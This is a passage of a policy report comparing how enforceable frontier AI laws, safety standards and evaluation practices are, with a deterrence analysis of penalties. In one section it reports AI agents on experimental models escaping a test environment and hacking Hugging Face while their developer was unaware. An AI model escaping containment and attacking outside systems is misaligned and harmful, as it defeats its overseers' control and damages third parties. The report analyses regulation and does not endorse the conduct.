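The law also protects whistleblowers and forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury, whereas a company following the EU Code must report such a theft within five days whether or not anyone is harmed.

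New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 because Governor Kathy Hochul agreed in December 2025 to sign it only if legislators amended it to bring it closer to California's law. The version they had passed would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law dropped that ban and kept the duty to publish a framework and follow it. It gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, less time than California allows, and creates a supervisory office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It applies from 1 January 2027.

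South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers much more than frontier models. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and take extra care with "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care and lending. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and have a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. A decree sets this threshold, so the government can change it without a new statute.

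South Korea's Act is legally binding, but the ministry cannot fine a company simply for breaching the safety duty. It must first order the company to correct the problem, and can fine it only if it disobeys. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is very little for a large foreign developer. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

| Law | Main duty for frontier developers | Incident reporting | Maximum penalty | Grace period | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
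|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | One year, to August 2026 | Information requests |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation | None after January 2026 | No known case |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a framework and follow it | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Applies from January 2027 | Not yet possible |
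| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Assess and reduce risk; monitor incidents | No general deadline | 30 million won | At least one year for fines | No fines during the grace period |

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and does not appear to have done so yet. The first public test came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a campaign group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI itself classed as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for any such model. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

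### Federal pre-emption in the United States

Congress could pre-empt the state laws by passing a federal statute that overrides them, and many AI companies would prefer one national rule to fifty. In July 2025, however, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

In December 2025, President Trump then tried to weaken the state laws without Congress. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress pre-empts it.

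The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, would block state laws on AI development for three years but let states regulate how people deploy and use AI. It would probably displace SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which regulate developers, while New York City's rules on hiring software might survive. In September, by contrast, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce that could set enforceable standards. Mills reports that the bill's penalties could reach $250,000 per violation per day, so a breach lasting more than four days could bring a larger penalty than California's maximum for a single violation.

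Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026. The Senate had not scheduled a committee vote on the Schatz-Warner bill when Mills wrote in October, and any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The next Congress is therefore less likely to pre-empt state laws without replacing them with federal duties.

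### Company plans as legal yardsticks

Critics object that these laws let companies write their own rules, including the thresholds for which models count as dangerous. Legal liability may even lead companies to write weaker plans, much as governments write cautious treaties to avoid breaching them. Anthropic, for example, publishes a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, so California cannot necessarily enforce a promise in the voluntary policy.

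Defenders reply that a published plan gives regulators and courts a standard to hold the company to. California's attorney general only has to show that a large developer did not follow its framework, whereas the FTC must also show that the broken promise mattered to customers. Publication also lets anyone compare developers' plans, and a company that weakens its plan must explain why.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports both sides. The Midas Project could make a specific legal accusation because the law required OpenAI to publish a framework and follow it. But OpenAI had written the disputed sentence and could offer its own interpretation of it. If the attorney general never brings such cases, companies will in practice remain the main interpreters of their own frameworks.

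The reply works better for the EU, where a company's duty to reduce systemic risk does not depend on its own plan. A company could follow its plan exactly and still break the law if the AI Office found that the plan allowed too much risk. The RAISE Act's original ban on unreasonably risky releases would have worked similarly. In California, by contrast, a regulator can penalise a company for lacking a plan, breaking it or lying about it, but cannot reject a plan for being too weak.

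The EU's advantage depends on whether officials can check what companies tell them. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell warn that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The developer of the vulnerability-finding model might set a high threshold, report that the model falls below it and release the model without special safeguards. That could be lawful in California if the company followed its framework and told the truth. In the EU, the AI Office could reject the threshold and order the company to add safeguards, but it would probably need to test the model first to know that they were necessary.

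## Technical safety standards and how they gain legal force

When a regulator tests a model, the developer can object that the regulator chose the wrong test or ran it badly. A technical standard can prevent much of this argument by specifying the test method in advance. Most standards bodies are private, and standards are voluntary when first published. Legislators, trade rules, customers and insurers can later pressure developers to follow them.

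### From proposal to publication

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee they set up in 2017. Their members are national standards bodies, one per country, such as the British Standards Institution. Companies, universities and ministries supply the experts, usually at their own expense.

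CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts. Their members include 34 national bodies (Euronews, 2025), which must adopt each European standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard. The IEEE, an association of engineers, works through individuals and companies instead of countries. National institutes such as America's NIST also publish guidance that standards committees often draw on.

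Work on an ISO standard begins when a member proposes it and enough others vote for the project and offer experts. A working group writes a draft, and the committee revises it until no important party has a sustained objection. National members then have twelve weeks to vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If members ask for technical changes, a final eight-week vote may follow.

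Developing an ISO standard usually takes about three years, and ISO reviews each standard at least every five years. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, came out in December 2023 after roughly three years of work, and OpenAI went from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in about the same period.

Faveri and colleagues cite a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and report that companies are unsure which to follow.

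### Four kinds of standard

A company that "meets an international AI standard" may have done very different things, depending on the kind of standard.

| Kind | What it fixes | Example | What following it would show about a vulnerability-finding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The meaning of terms | ISO/IEC 22989, on AI concepts | Nothing |
| Management system | How an organisation runs its work | ISO/IEC 42001 | Its developer has a process for handling risk |
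| Test method | How to measure something | ISO/IEC TS 4213, on the performance of classifiers | Testers measured its abilities in an agreed way |
| Product performance | The result a product must achieve | EN 1078, on bicycle helmets | It stayed within an agreed limit |

The helmet standard sets both a test method and a performance limit. Testers drop a helmet containing a dummy head onto an anvil, and the helmet fails if the head's deceleration exceeds 250 times the acceleration of gravity. No standards body has set a comparable limit on a frontier model's capabilities.

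### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality and how staff can report concerns. The organisation chooses which parts of its business to include and how much risk to accept, and it can leave out controls if it explains why.

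ISO leaves certification to outside firms. A company hires one of these firms, and the auditors read the company's documents, interview its staff and sample its records to see whether it follows its own procedures. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. The auditors do not attack the company's models or measure what the models can do.

A certificate is therefore evidence that an organisation runs a process, but it provides very little information about any particular model. Anthropic announced that it had been certified in January 2025. Its auditors could not have told a customer whether the safeguards on Fable 5, released seventeen months later, would withstand the technique that Amazon's researchers found. A company can also comply fully with the standard while accepting a level of risk that outsiders would reject.

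A sound process might still make safe products more likely. ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to have measured this well, but an older standard with much the same structure has a long record.

### Evidence from ISO 14001

ISO 14001, an environmental management standard first published in 1996, requires a company to set environmental goals, plan how to reach them and check its progress, but it sets no limit on pollution. Hundreds of thousands of sites are certified to it.

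To measure a standard's effect, researchers try to compare certified factories with uncertified ones that were equally likely to certify. A simpler comparison would mislead, because better-run firms may be more likely to seek a certificate, and their factories would look cleaner even if the standard had changed nothing. It could also understate the standard's effect if polluters seek certificates to repair their reputations.

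Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,700 American facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, modelling both the decision to certify and its effects. They found that certification improved compliance with the law. In a companion study, they found that certified facilities also cut their toxic emissions faster. Michael Toffel matched certified American factories with similar uncertified ones. He found that cleaner factories were more likely to adopt the standard, which confirms the selection problem, but that certified factories also improved more afterwards.

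Results from other countries are weaker. Philippe Barla (2007) tracked monthly discharges from 37 pulp and paper plants in Quebec between 1997 and 2003, and found that certification reduced neither suspended solids nor the volume of waste water. In Mexico, Allen Blackman (2012) found that factories were more likely to become certified after regulators fined them, but saw no large or lasting improvement in their compliance.

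The American results are still better than those for Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. Its members improved more slowly than other firms while they largely assessed themselves. Toffel suggests that independent certification explains the difference. Statistical matching cannot rule out other causes, such as a new manager who both cleans up a plant and applies for a certificate.

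Outside auditors are also not always independent. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of readings for airborne particles were over the legal limit, while independent checks found that 59 per cent were. The researchers then assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they inspected polluted less. Companies seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certificates choose and pay their auditors, as the Gujarat factories did at first, although accreditation bodies supervise the certification firms.

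### Routes from voluntary text to obligation

A legislature can make a standard compulsory by naming it in a law. Many American states have done this with the National Electrical Code, which a private fire-safety association writes. AI laws have given standards less force. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, offered a legal defence to companies that corrected their own violations and followed a recognised framework such as ISO/IEC 42001. California's SB 53 makes large developers explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but does not oblige them to adopt any.

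The EU's harmonised standards attract companies because those that follow them are presumed to comply with the law, and a regulator must rebut that presumption before it can act against such a company. For *European AI Standards* (2025), Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 European organisations developing AI, including Mistral. They call the standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the AI Act.

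The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments that regulate goods to base their rules on relevant international standards where they exist, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for the governments' aims. A rule that follows such a standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the EU for reserving the name "sardines" for one European species, because an international food standard allowed sellers to use the name, with a qualifier, for other species.

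The agreement covers goods, so it would apply to a medical device or a robot that contains AI. It probably does not cover a model that customers use over the internet, which is closer to a service.

Governments can also require their suppliers to meet a standard. Since 2014, Britain has required firms bidding for certain government contracts to hold a cybersecurity certificate called Cyber Essentials. In the United States, ExecutiveGov reports that NIST's AI centre has begun working with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, on ways to evaluate AI systems.

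Private buyers can do the same. Carmakers, for example, commonly refuse to buy parts from factories that lack a certificate for the industry's quality standard.

American fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s, because faulty wiring was costing them money. An insurer could similarly charge an AI developer more for skipping an agreed test. But to set a fair price, the insurer needs to know how often accidents happen and how much they cost. Insurers have little such data for frontier models, and the worst accidents could cost more than any insurer can pay.

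### Why the European standards ran late

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in 2023 to write standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Euronews reported in April 2025 that the bodies would miss their August 2025 deadline and finish in 2026.

Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, attributes the delay partly to a tight timetable and too few resources for a complex job. The committee, JTC 21, is also one of the largest and most diverse that European standards bodies have had in recent memory, and it needs broad agreement.

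The committee could not simply copy international standards either, because some of the Act's requirements had no counterpart in them. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, helps an organisation manage risks according to its own objectives, whereas the Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and rights. The committee therefore drafted a separate European standard for quality management, prEN 18286, which was released for public comment in late 2025.

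In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to finish the standards by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would complete six of the most delayed drafts. The bodies would also publish a draft directly after a successful public vote, skipping the usual final vote, according to Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned these shortcuts could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

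After a standard is published, the European Commission must check it against the AI Act and cite it in the EU's Official Journal before the presumption of compliance applies. The Commission does not appear to have cited any standard for the Act by early December 2026. Some documents in the package will never give rise to this presumption. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes one that explains how the standards fit together but contains no requirements.

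Postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 gives companies more time to prepare. It does not help developers of frontier models, because the standards the Commission requested do not cover the separate duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

### Standards for testing frontier models

No recognised standards body appears to have finished a standard for measuring a frontier model's dangerous capabilities and deciding whether they are acceptable. ISO and IEC have published a general overview of AI testing and have been working on a document about red-teaming. Most of the detailed advice comes from government institutes and independent evaluators, and it has no formal status as a standard.

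In early 2026 NIST published draft best practices for automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores its answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on this draft. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States founded the Network in November 2024 as a group of AI safety institutes. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the Network changed its name and mandate in December 2025.

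UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points that the members agree on. For example, evaluators should state their purpose in advance, report their methods so that others can repeat them, and give the uncertainty in their results. Members had not settled how much sensitive detail to publish, or how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it.

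The Network completed its first guidance document in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to define exactly what they want to measure, choose an existing test that measures it, and check that the test is neither too easy nor too hard. They should also try to get the model's best performance, since a badly worded instruction can hide an ability. If another AI model grades the answers, they should compare a sample of its grades with human judgements.

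The document does not cover red-teaming, agents that carry out long tasks, how likely a model is to misbehave, how much it helps a person do harm, or how to interpret results. An evaluator of the vulnerability-finding model would need guidance on all of these. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan further guidance, especially on agents.

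Other proposals concern who does the testing. In September 2026 more than a hundred researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under its conditions, evaluators would keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. AI companies would not own or govern an evaluator, or have other significant business with it. These conditions would deal with part of the problem that Duflo and colleagues found in Gujarat, but the AI company could still choose its evaluator.

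### How far results differed in joint tests

The Network has published three joint testing exercises. The pilot, in late 2024, gives the clearest comparison between testers, because the American, British and Singaporean institutes separately gave the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, the same two tests. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives these scores:

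| Test | Singapore | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, first results | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| School mathematics, after correction | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% |

On the mathematics test, the institutes shared their code and transcripts to find out why their scores differed. They traced this to how the software extracted the final answer and how long the model could write. Correcting these differences reduced the largest gap between scores from 6.5 points to 1.6.

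On the reading test, the institutes deliberately used different instructions. The American team gave the model more detailed directions and asked it to reason step by step, and the model scored more than nine points higher than in the British test. A law imposing extra duties on models that scored above 80 per cent would have covered this model after the American test but not after the other two.

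The second exercise, in early 2025, tested the safeguards of two openly available models in ten languages. Singapore ran all the tests, and Australia and Japan repeated those in Mandarin and Japanese. The report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) by Vij, Chua and colleagues, gives no overall figure for how far the repeated results differed. It does show that an AI judge's assessments differed from human ones on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers, 15 per cent of Telugu answers, and more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages.

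The AI judge's mistakes could make a model look safer than it was. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, human reviewers found 81 unacceptable, and the AI judge passed 40 of these. It never rejected an answer that the reviewers had accepted. A common mistake was approving answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents that could use tools. Two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases on average, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. In a separate part on hacking, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office first ran two models with the same settings, then each varied different settings. The choice of test affected success rates far more than changing the instructions or removing a single tool.

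The published accounts of this exercise also contradict each other. According to UK AISI's summary, model F became less accurate when testers made its output more random, while model E was largely unaffected. The full report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) by Seah, Zheng and colleagues, has the two models the other way round. The error is minor, but an official who relied on the summary would adjust the wrong model.

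These exercises were meant to improve methods, and none was a safety check on an unreleased frontier model. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, is not listed as a participant in the second or third. Not every member ran tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud for the third exercise, but the published records do not show it running a model in any of them. They do not show Canada running one either, so national wealth does not fully explain the division of work. Either country may have chosen its role.

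### Criticisms of standards-making

Critics object that companies dominate the committees. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of JTC 21 in January 2025 and found that 55 per cent worked for companies or consultancies. The European Ombudsman described a complaint involving questions to the Commission about the committee's transparency and the range of its experts. Outsiders also find the work hard to follow. A contributor to the AI Standards Hub built a public website to track the European drafts because people had previously needed access to committee meetings, or had to piece together fragments of minutes, to get a clear picture.

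Defenders of industry's role in writing standards answer that companies know the technology best and that national standards bodies cast the formal votes. EU rules also require standards bodies to help consumer groups, trade unions and small firms take part. But attending meetings for three years costs money, and a large company can send several people to the national committees that decide how their country votes. Industry expertise is most useful for deciding how to measure a model's accuracy, and it gives companies no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept.

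Another complaint is that people have to pay to read rules that affect them. A copy of ISO/IEC 42001 costs roughly 200 Swiss francs, and a company may need several standards that refer to one another. Standards bodies reply that sales fund their work and that giving the texts away would make them more dependent on industry or governments. The EU's Court of Justice weakened this defence in 2024, when it ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing four of them, on toy safety. Governments could pay the bodies to make standards with legal force free to read, which would cost little compared with enforcing the law.

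Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that the AI Act would leave value judgements to standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. For example, an engineer who sets an acceptable error rate for exam-marking software also decides how many students will receive the wrong grade. A committee can specify only how to measure and report errors, but then someone else must set the limit. If legislators and regulators do not, the company will set its own, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission reviews each European standard, which gives a public authority some control, but only after the committee has made most of the choices.

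The objection that the science is not ready is strongest for frontier models. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of evaluation science and the independence of evaluators, even as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with evaluators. A standard takes years to write, and a test can become too easy for new models sooner than that. The mathematics test in the Network's pilot was already too easy to distinguish the best models. A fixed test also gives developers a reason to train for it.

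While standards bodies wait, each developer continues to use its own methods and outsiders cannot compare the results. Standards bodies can publish provisional specifications, which they can revise sooner than full standards, and start with the parts that are ready. The pilot's mathematics scores converged once the testers had shared their code and transcripts, so a standard could already require evaluators to record their instructions, output limits and scoring rules. A pass mark for vulnerability-finding models would be premature while different evaluators' scores on the same test can still differ by nine points.

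## Comparing enforceability

Even if evaluators agreed on a test for vulnerability-finding models, a developer in a hurry might skip it. Penalizing the developer requires five things. The rule must set out a clear duty, and someone must be able to detect a breach. A public body must have jurisdiction over the developer, a sanction to impose, and the staff and will to bring a case. If any of these is missing, the developer escapes the penalty. New York City's hiring law, for example, provides for daily fines but lacks an effective way to detect violations.

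### The chain after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, and OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face contacted it. Hugging Face therefore detected the problem before OpenAI or any regulator did. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post.

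California's SB 53 was already in force, but the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the AI Act that found a related gap, the lack of any duty to report near misses.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November the state sued OpenAI under older state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face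 hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

A determined authority can thus sometimes work around a gap in an AI statute, but it will probably have to prove more than it would under a law that plainly required secure test environments. This case also began only after an attack on another company. The state might never notice a developer that skipped a test but had no accident.

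The table applies the five links to the main instruments described so far.

| Instrument | Duty | Detection | Body with jurisdiction | Sanction | Capacity and will |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Vague | Reviews of governments, not companies | None over companies | None | None needed |
| Seoul commitments | Assess risks; publish a framework | Outsiders read what companies publish | None | None, unless a false promise breaks consumer or securities law | Little tested |
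| White House accord, 2026 | Accept audits | Hired auditors | None named | None announced | Untested |
| American voluntary review | None; developers may decline | Tests of models that developers submit | Agencies may test but not block | None in the order | Strong informal pressure |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Run a risk process | Yearly audits | Certification firm, by contract | Loss of certificate | Depends on an auditor the company pays |
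| Japan's AI Act | Cooperate with policy | Official investigations | Government ministries | None | Advice and requests |
| EU AI Act, frontier models | Evaluate models and reduce risk | Information requests, model evaluations, complaints, whistleblowers | AI Office | Fines; withdrawal from the market | Information requests so far |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | Published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblowers | Attorney general | Fines | Sued OpenAI, but under older laws |
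| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a framework and follow it | Published frameworks, incident reports | Attorney general | Fines | Applies from January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Assess and reduce risk | Official investigations | Science ministry | Small fine for disobeying an order | No fines for at least a year |

Only the last four have every link on paper. Their weakest link in practice is usually the ability to check what a developer says. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that California, whose approach Illinois has followed, still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The AI Office has more people for this work than most regulators. Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that it had over 140 staff, more than 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s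 AI Office*.

### The expected penalty

A complete chain still won't deter a developer if breaking the rule is worth more than the likely punishment. The standard way to compare the two comes from the economist Gary Becker. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974) assumes that people break a rule when they expect to do better by breaking it than by using their time and money another way.

A company that cares only about its average profit gains from breaking a rule if the profit from doing so, G, is greater than the average penalty, p × F, where p is the chance of being penalized and F is the size of the penalty. To deter the company, p must be higher than G ÷ F.

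A hypothetical developer with a turnover of $50 billion would gain $200 million by skipping a month of testing and releasing its model early. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be $1.5 billion, so it deters the developer only if the chance of paying it is above about 13 per cent ($200 million divided by $1.5 billion).

That threshold is harder to reach than it may sound, because p is the chance of detection multiplied by the chances that a case is brought and won. If the AI Office detected half of all breaches, brought cases over half of those and won half of its cases, p would be 12.5 per cent, and skipping the test would still be profitable. The 3 per cent fine is also the maximum. A fine of 1 per cent, or $500 million, would need a 40 per cent chance of punishment to deter a company from skipping the test.

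California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would not deter this developer even if punishment were certain, because the developer would lose only 0.5 per cent of its gain. New York's fine for a first violation has the same limit, and South Korea's fine is smaller. The American voluntary review carries no fine, so p × F is zero. These results depend on the hypothetical gain. If skipping the test saved only $500,000, California's maximum penalty would deter the developer whenever p exceeded 50 per cent.

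### Whether likelihood or size matters more

In this simple formula, doubling the chance of a penalty (p) has the same effect as doubling its size (F). Becker pointed out that this gives governments a reason to prefer rare, heavy fines, because catching offenders costs money, while a fine only moves money from the offender to the state. A regulator could save on inspectors by raising F and letting p fall.

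Most research on crime suggests instead that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity. Becker noted that people with judicial experience believed this, and that early studies of seven serious crimes across American states usually agreed. In Becker's model, this implies that offenders like taking risks. In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found much stronger evidence that the certainty of being caught deters people than that long sentences do. But some of the case against severity applies only to prison. The University of Michigan Population Studies Center's *Mueller-Smith's work contradicts Becker's theory* (2015) describes evidence that long sentences turn prisoners into career criminals, which a fine would not do to a company.

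Evidence about companies is more relevant here. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. In the year after a regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds. Most of the improvement came from mills that had not been fined but had learned that the regulator was willing to impose fines. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

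This suggests that the AI Office's first fine might deter developers more than the statutory maximum does. However, regulators can detect violations more easily at mills than at AI developers, because mills regularly report their discharges. More frequent fines also deter violations only if they are large enough, and the hypothetical developer could pay California's $1 million penalty after every release and still profit.

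Very large penalties can make punishment less likely. Becker mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe. The Commission might similarly hesitate to withdraw a model that thousands of European businesses use.

### Costs outside the formula

If the Commission withdrew the model, the developer could lose far more than the fine. Suppose six months without European customers cost it $2 billion in profit. With the maximum fine, the total penalty would be $3.5 billion, and the chance of being penalised needed to deter the developer would fall from 13 to under 6 per cent. Exclusion can also happen quickly, as when American export controls led Anthropic to take two models offline in June 2026.

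A voluntary review can have some force if developers risk losing government contracts by declining it. If declining meant a 50 per cent chance of losing contracts worth $500 million in profit, the expected loss would be $250 million, which is more than the developer would gain by skipping the review. This risk would not affect a developer with no government business.

Lawsuits matter most when skipping the test could lead to a costly accident. A 1 per cent chance of paying $10 billion in damages would cost the developer $100 million on average. That halves the net gain from skipping the test, so the EU's fine would need only about a 7 per cent chance of being paid to deter the developer, but California's would still be too small. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to worry about the very worst accidents.

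A court order to surrender profits, such as Bonta wants, does little to deter a developer unless it is very likely to be caught. If California took back the whole $200 million and added a $1 million fine, the developer would end up only $1 million worse off when caught, and would keep the $200 million when it escaped. The chance of being caught would have to exceed 99.5 per cent before the developer could expect to lose money by breaking the law.

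Small penalties can add up over repeated violations, depending on how a court counts them. If each violation carried a $1 million fine, the invented developer would need to commit more than 200 before the fines exceeded its gain. Counting by the day might not be enough, since the $250,000 a day in the Schatz-Warner bill would come to $7.5 million for a month of skipped testing. Courts sometimes count much more finely. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

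How much a company's reputation suffers depends on whom it has harmed. Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues found that when American companies falsified their accounts, the damage to their reputations cost shareholders more than seven times as much as the legal penalties. For environmental violations, the fall in share value was about as large as the legal penalties, so there was little sign of a separate reputational loss. Investors rely on a company's accounts, whereas the victims of pollution often have no dealings with the company. Skipping a test of an AI model's ability to find vulnerabilities would also mostly endanger people who have no dealings with its developer. Even if reputational losses added seven times California's $1 million penalty, the total would be only $8 million.

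Some managers will obey a law even when the penalty for breaking it is small. Becker's model allows for this by treating "law-abidingness" as a separate influence on conduct. Company law strengthens that influence, since courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, do not let directors knowingly break the law for profit. If the hypothetical developer's directors took that duty seriously, SB 53 could change their decision despite its small fine. A voluntary review could not influence them through that duty, because declining it is legal. Law-abidingness helps to explain why some New York employers gave up AI hiring tools under a law that the city barely enforced.

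### What large maximum fines did for data protection

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018 and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. It is therefore a useful test of whether high maximum fines lead to enforcement.

Regulators have imposed some large fines under the GDPR. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) puts the total since 2018 at €7.1 billion, including about €1.2 billion in the latest year, and reports that nine of the ten largest fines were against big technology companies. Ireland's regulator imposed the largest, €1.2 billion, on Meta in 2023. That was about 1 per cent of Meta's revenue in the previous year, or little more than a quarter of the GDPR's maximum. If the Commission fined the invented AI developer a similar share of the AI Act's maximum, it would have to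 punish about half of all breaches to deter the developer.

Fines are also rare. The privacy campaign group noyb analysed official statistics for 2018 to 2023, and its *Data Protection Day* (2025) reports that only 1.3 per cent of cases before national regulators ended in a fine. This figure may understate the chance that a breach leads to a fine, because many complaints may have been unfounded, or overstate it, because breaches that nobody reported are not counted. The chance may well be higher for the largest companies, which attract most of the big cases.

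Slovakia's regulator imposed fines in 6.84 per cent of cases and the Dutch regulator in 0.03 per cent, although both had the same law and the same maximum fine. Any differences in how the two countries count cases are unlikely to explain a gap of more than two hundredfold. Funding does not fully explain it either, since the Dutch regulator's budget grew by 62 per cent in four years without a significant increase in fines.

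Of the 159 enforcement measures in EU-level GDPR cases by late 2022, 64 per cent were only reprimands, according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023). Outside pressure produced some of the tougher results. The privacy group noyb attributes almost 40 per cent of the value of all GDPR fines up to 2023 to its own litigation. The GDPR lets people take a regulator to court if it fails to handle their complaint. Under the AI Act, people can complain about developers but have no comparable right.

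Even a large fine may remain unpaid for years. *Data Protection Commission owed over €4 billion in fines* (Foxe, 2026) reports that Ireland's regulator imposed €4.04 billion in fines over six years and had collected €20 million, about 0.5 per cent. Most of the cases were under appeal, and the regulator cannot collect a fine under Irish law until a court confirms it. Delay weakens deterrence because the company can use the money in the meantime. If the hypothetical developer could earn 10 per cent a year, a $1.5 billion fine due in five years would be equivalent to paying about $930 million today. The chance of being fined needed to deter it would rise from 13 to about 21 per cent.

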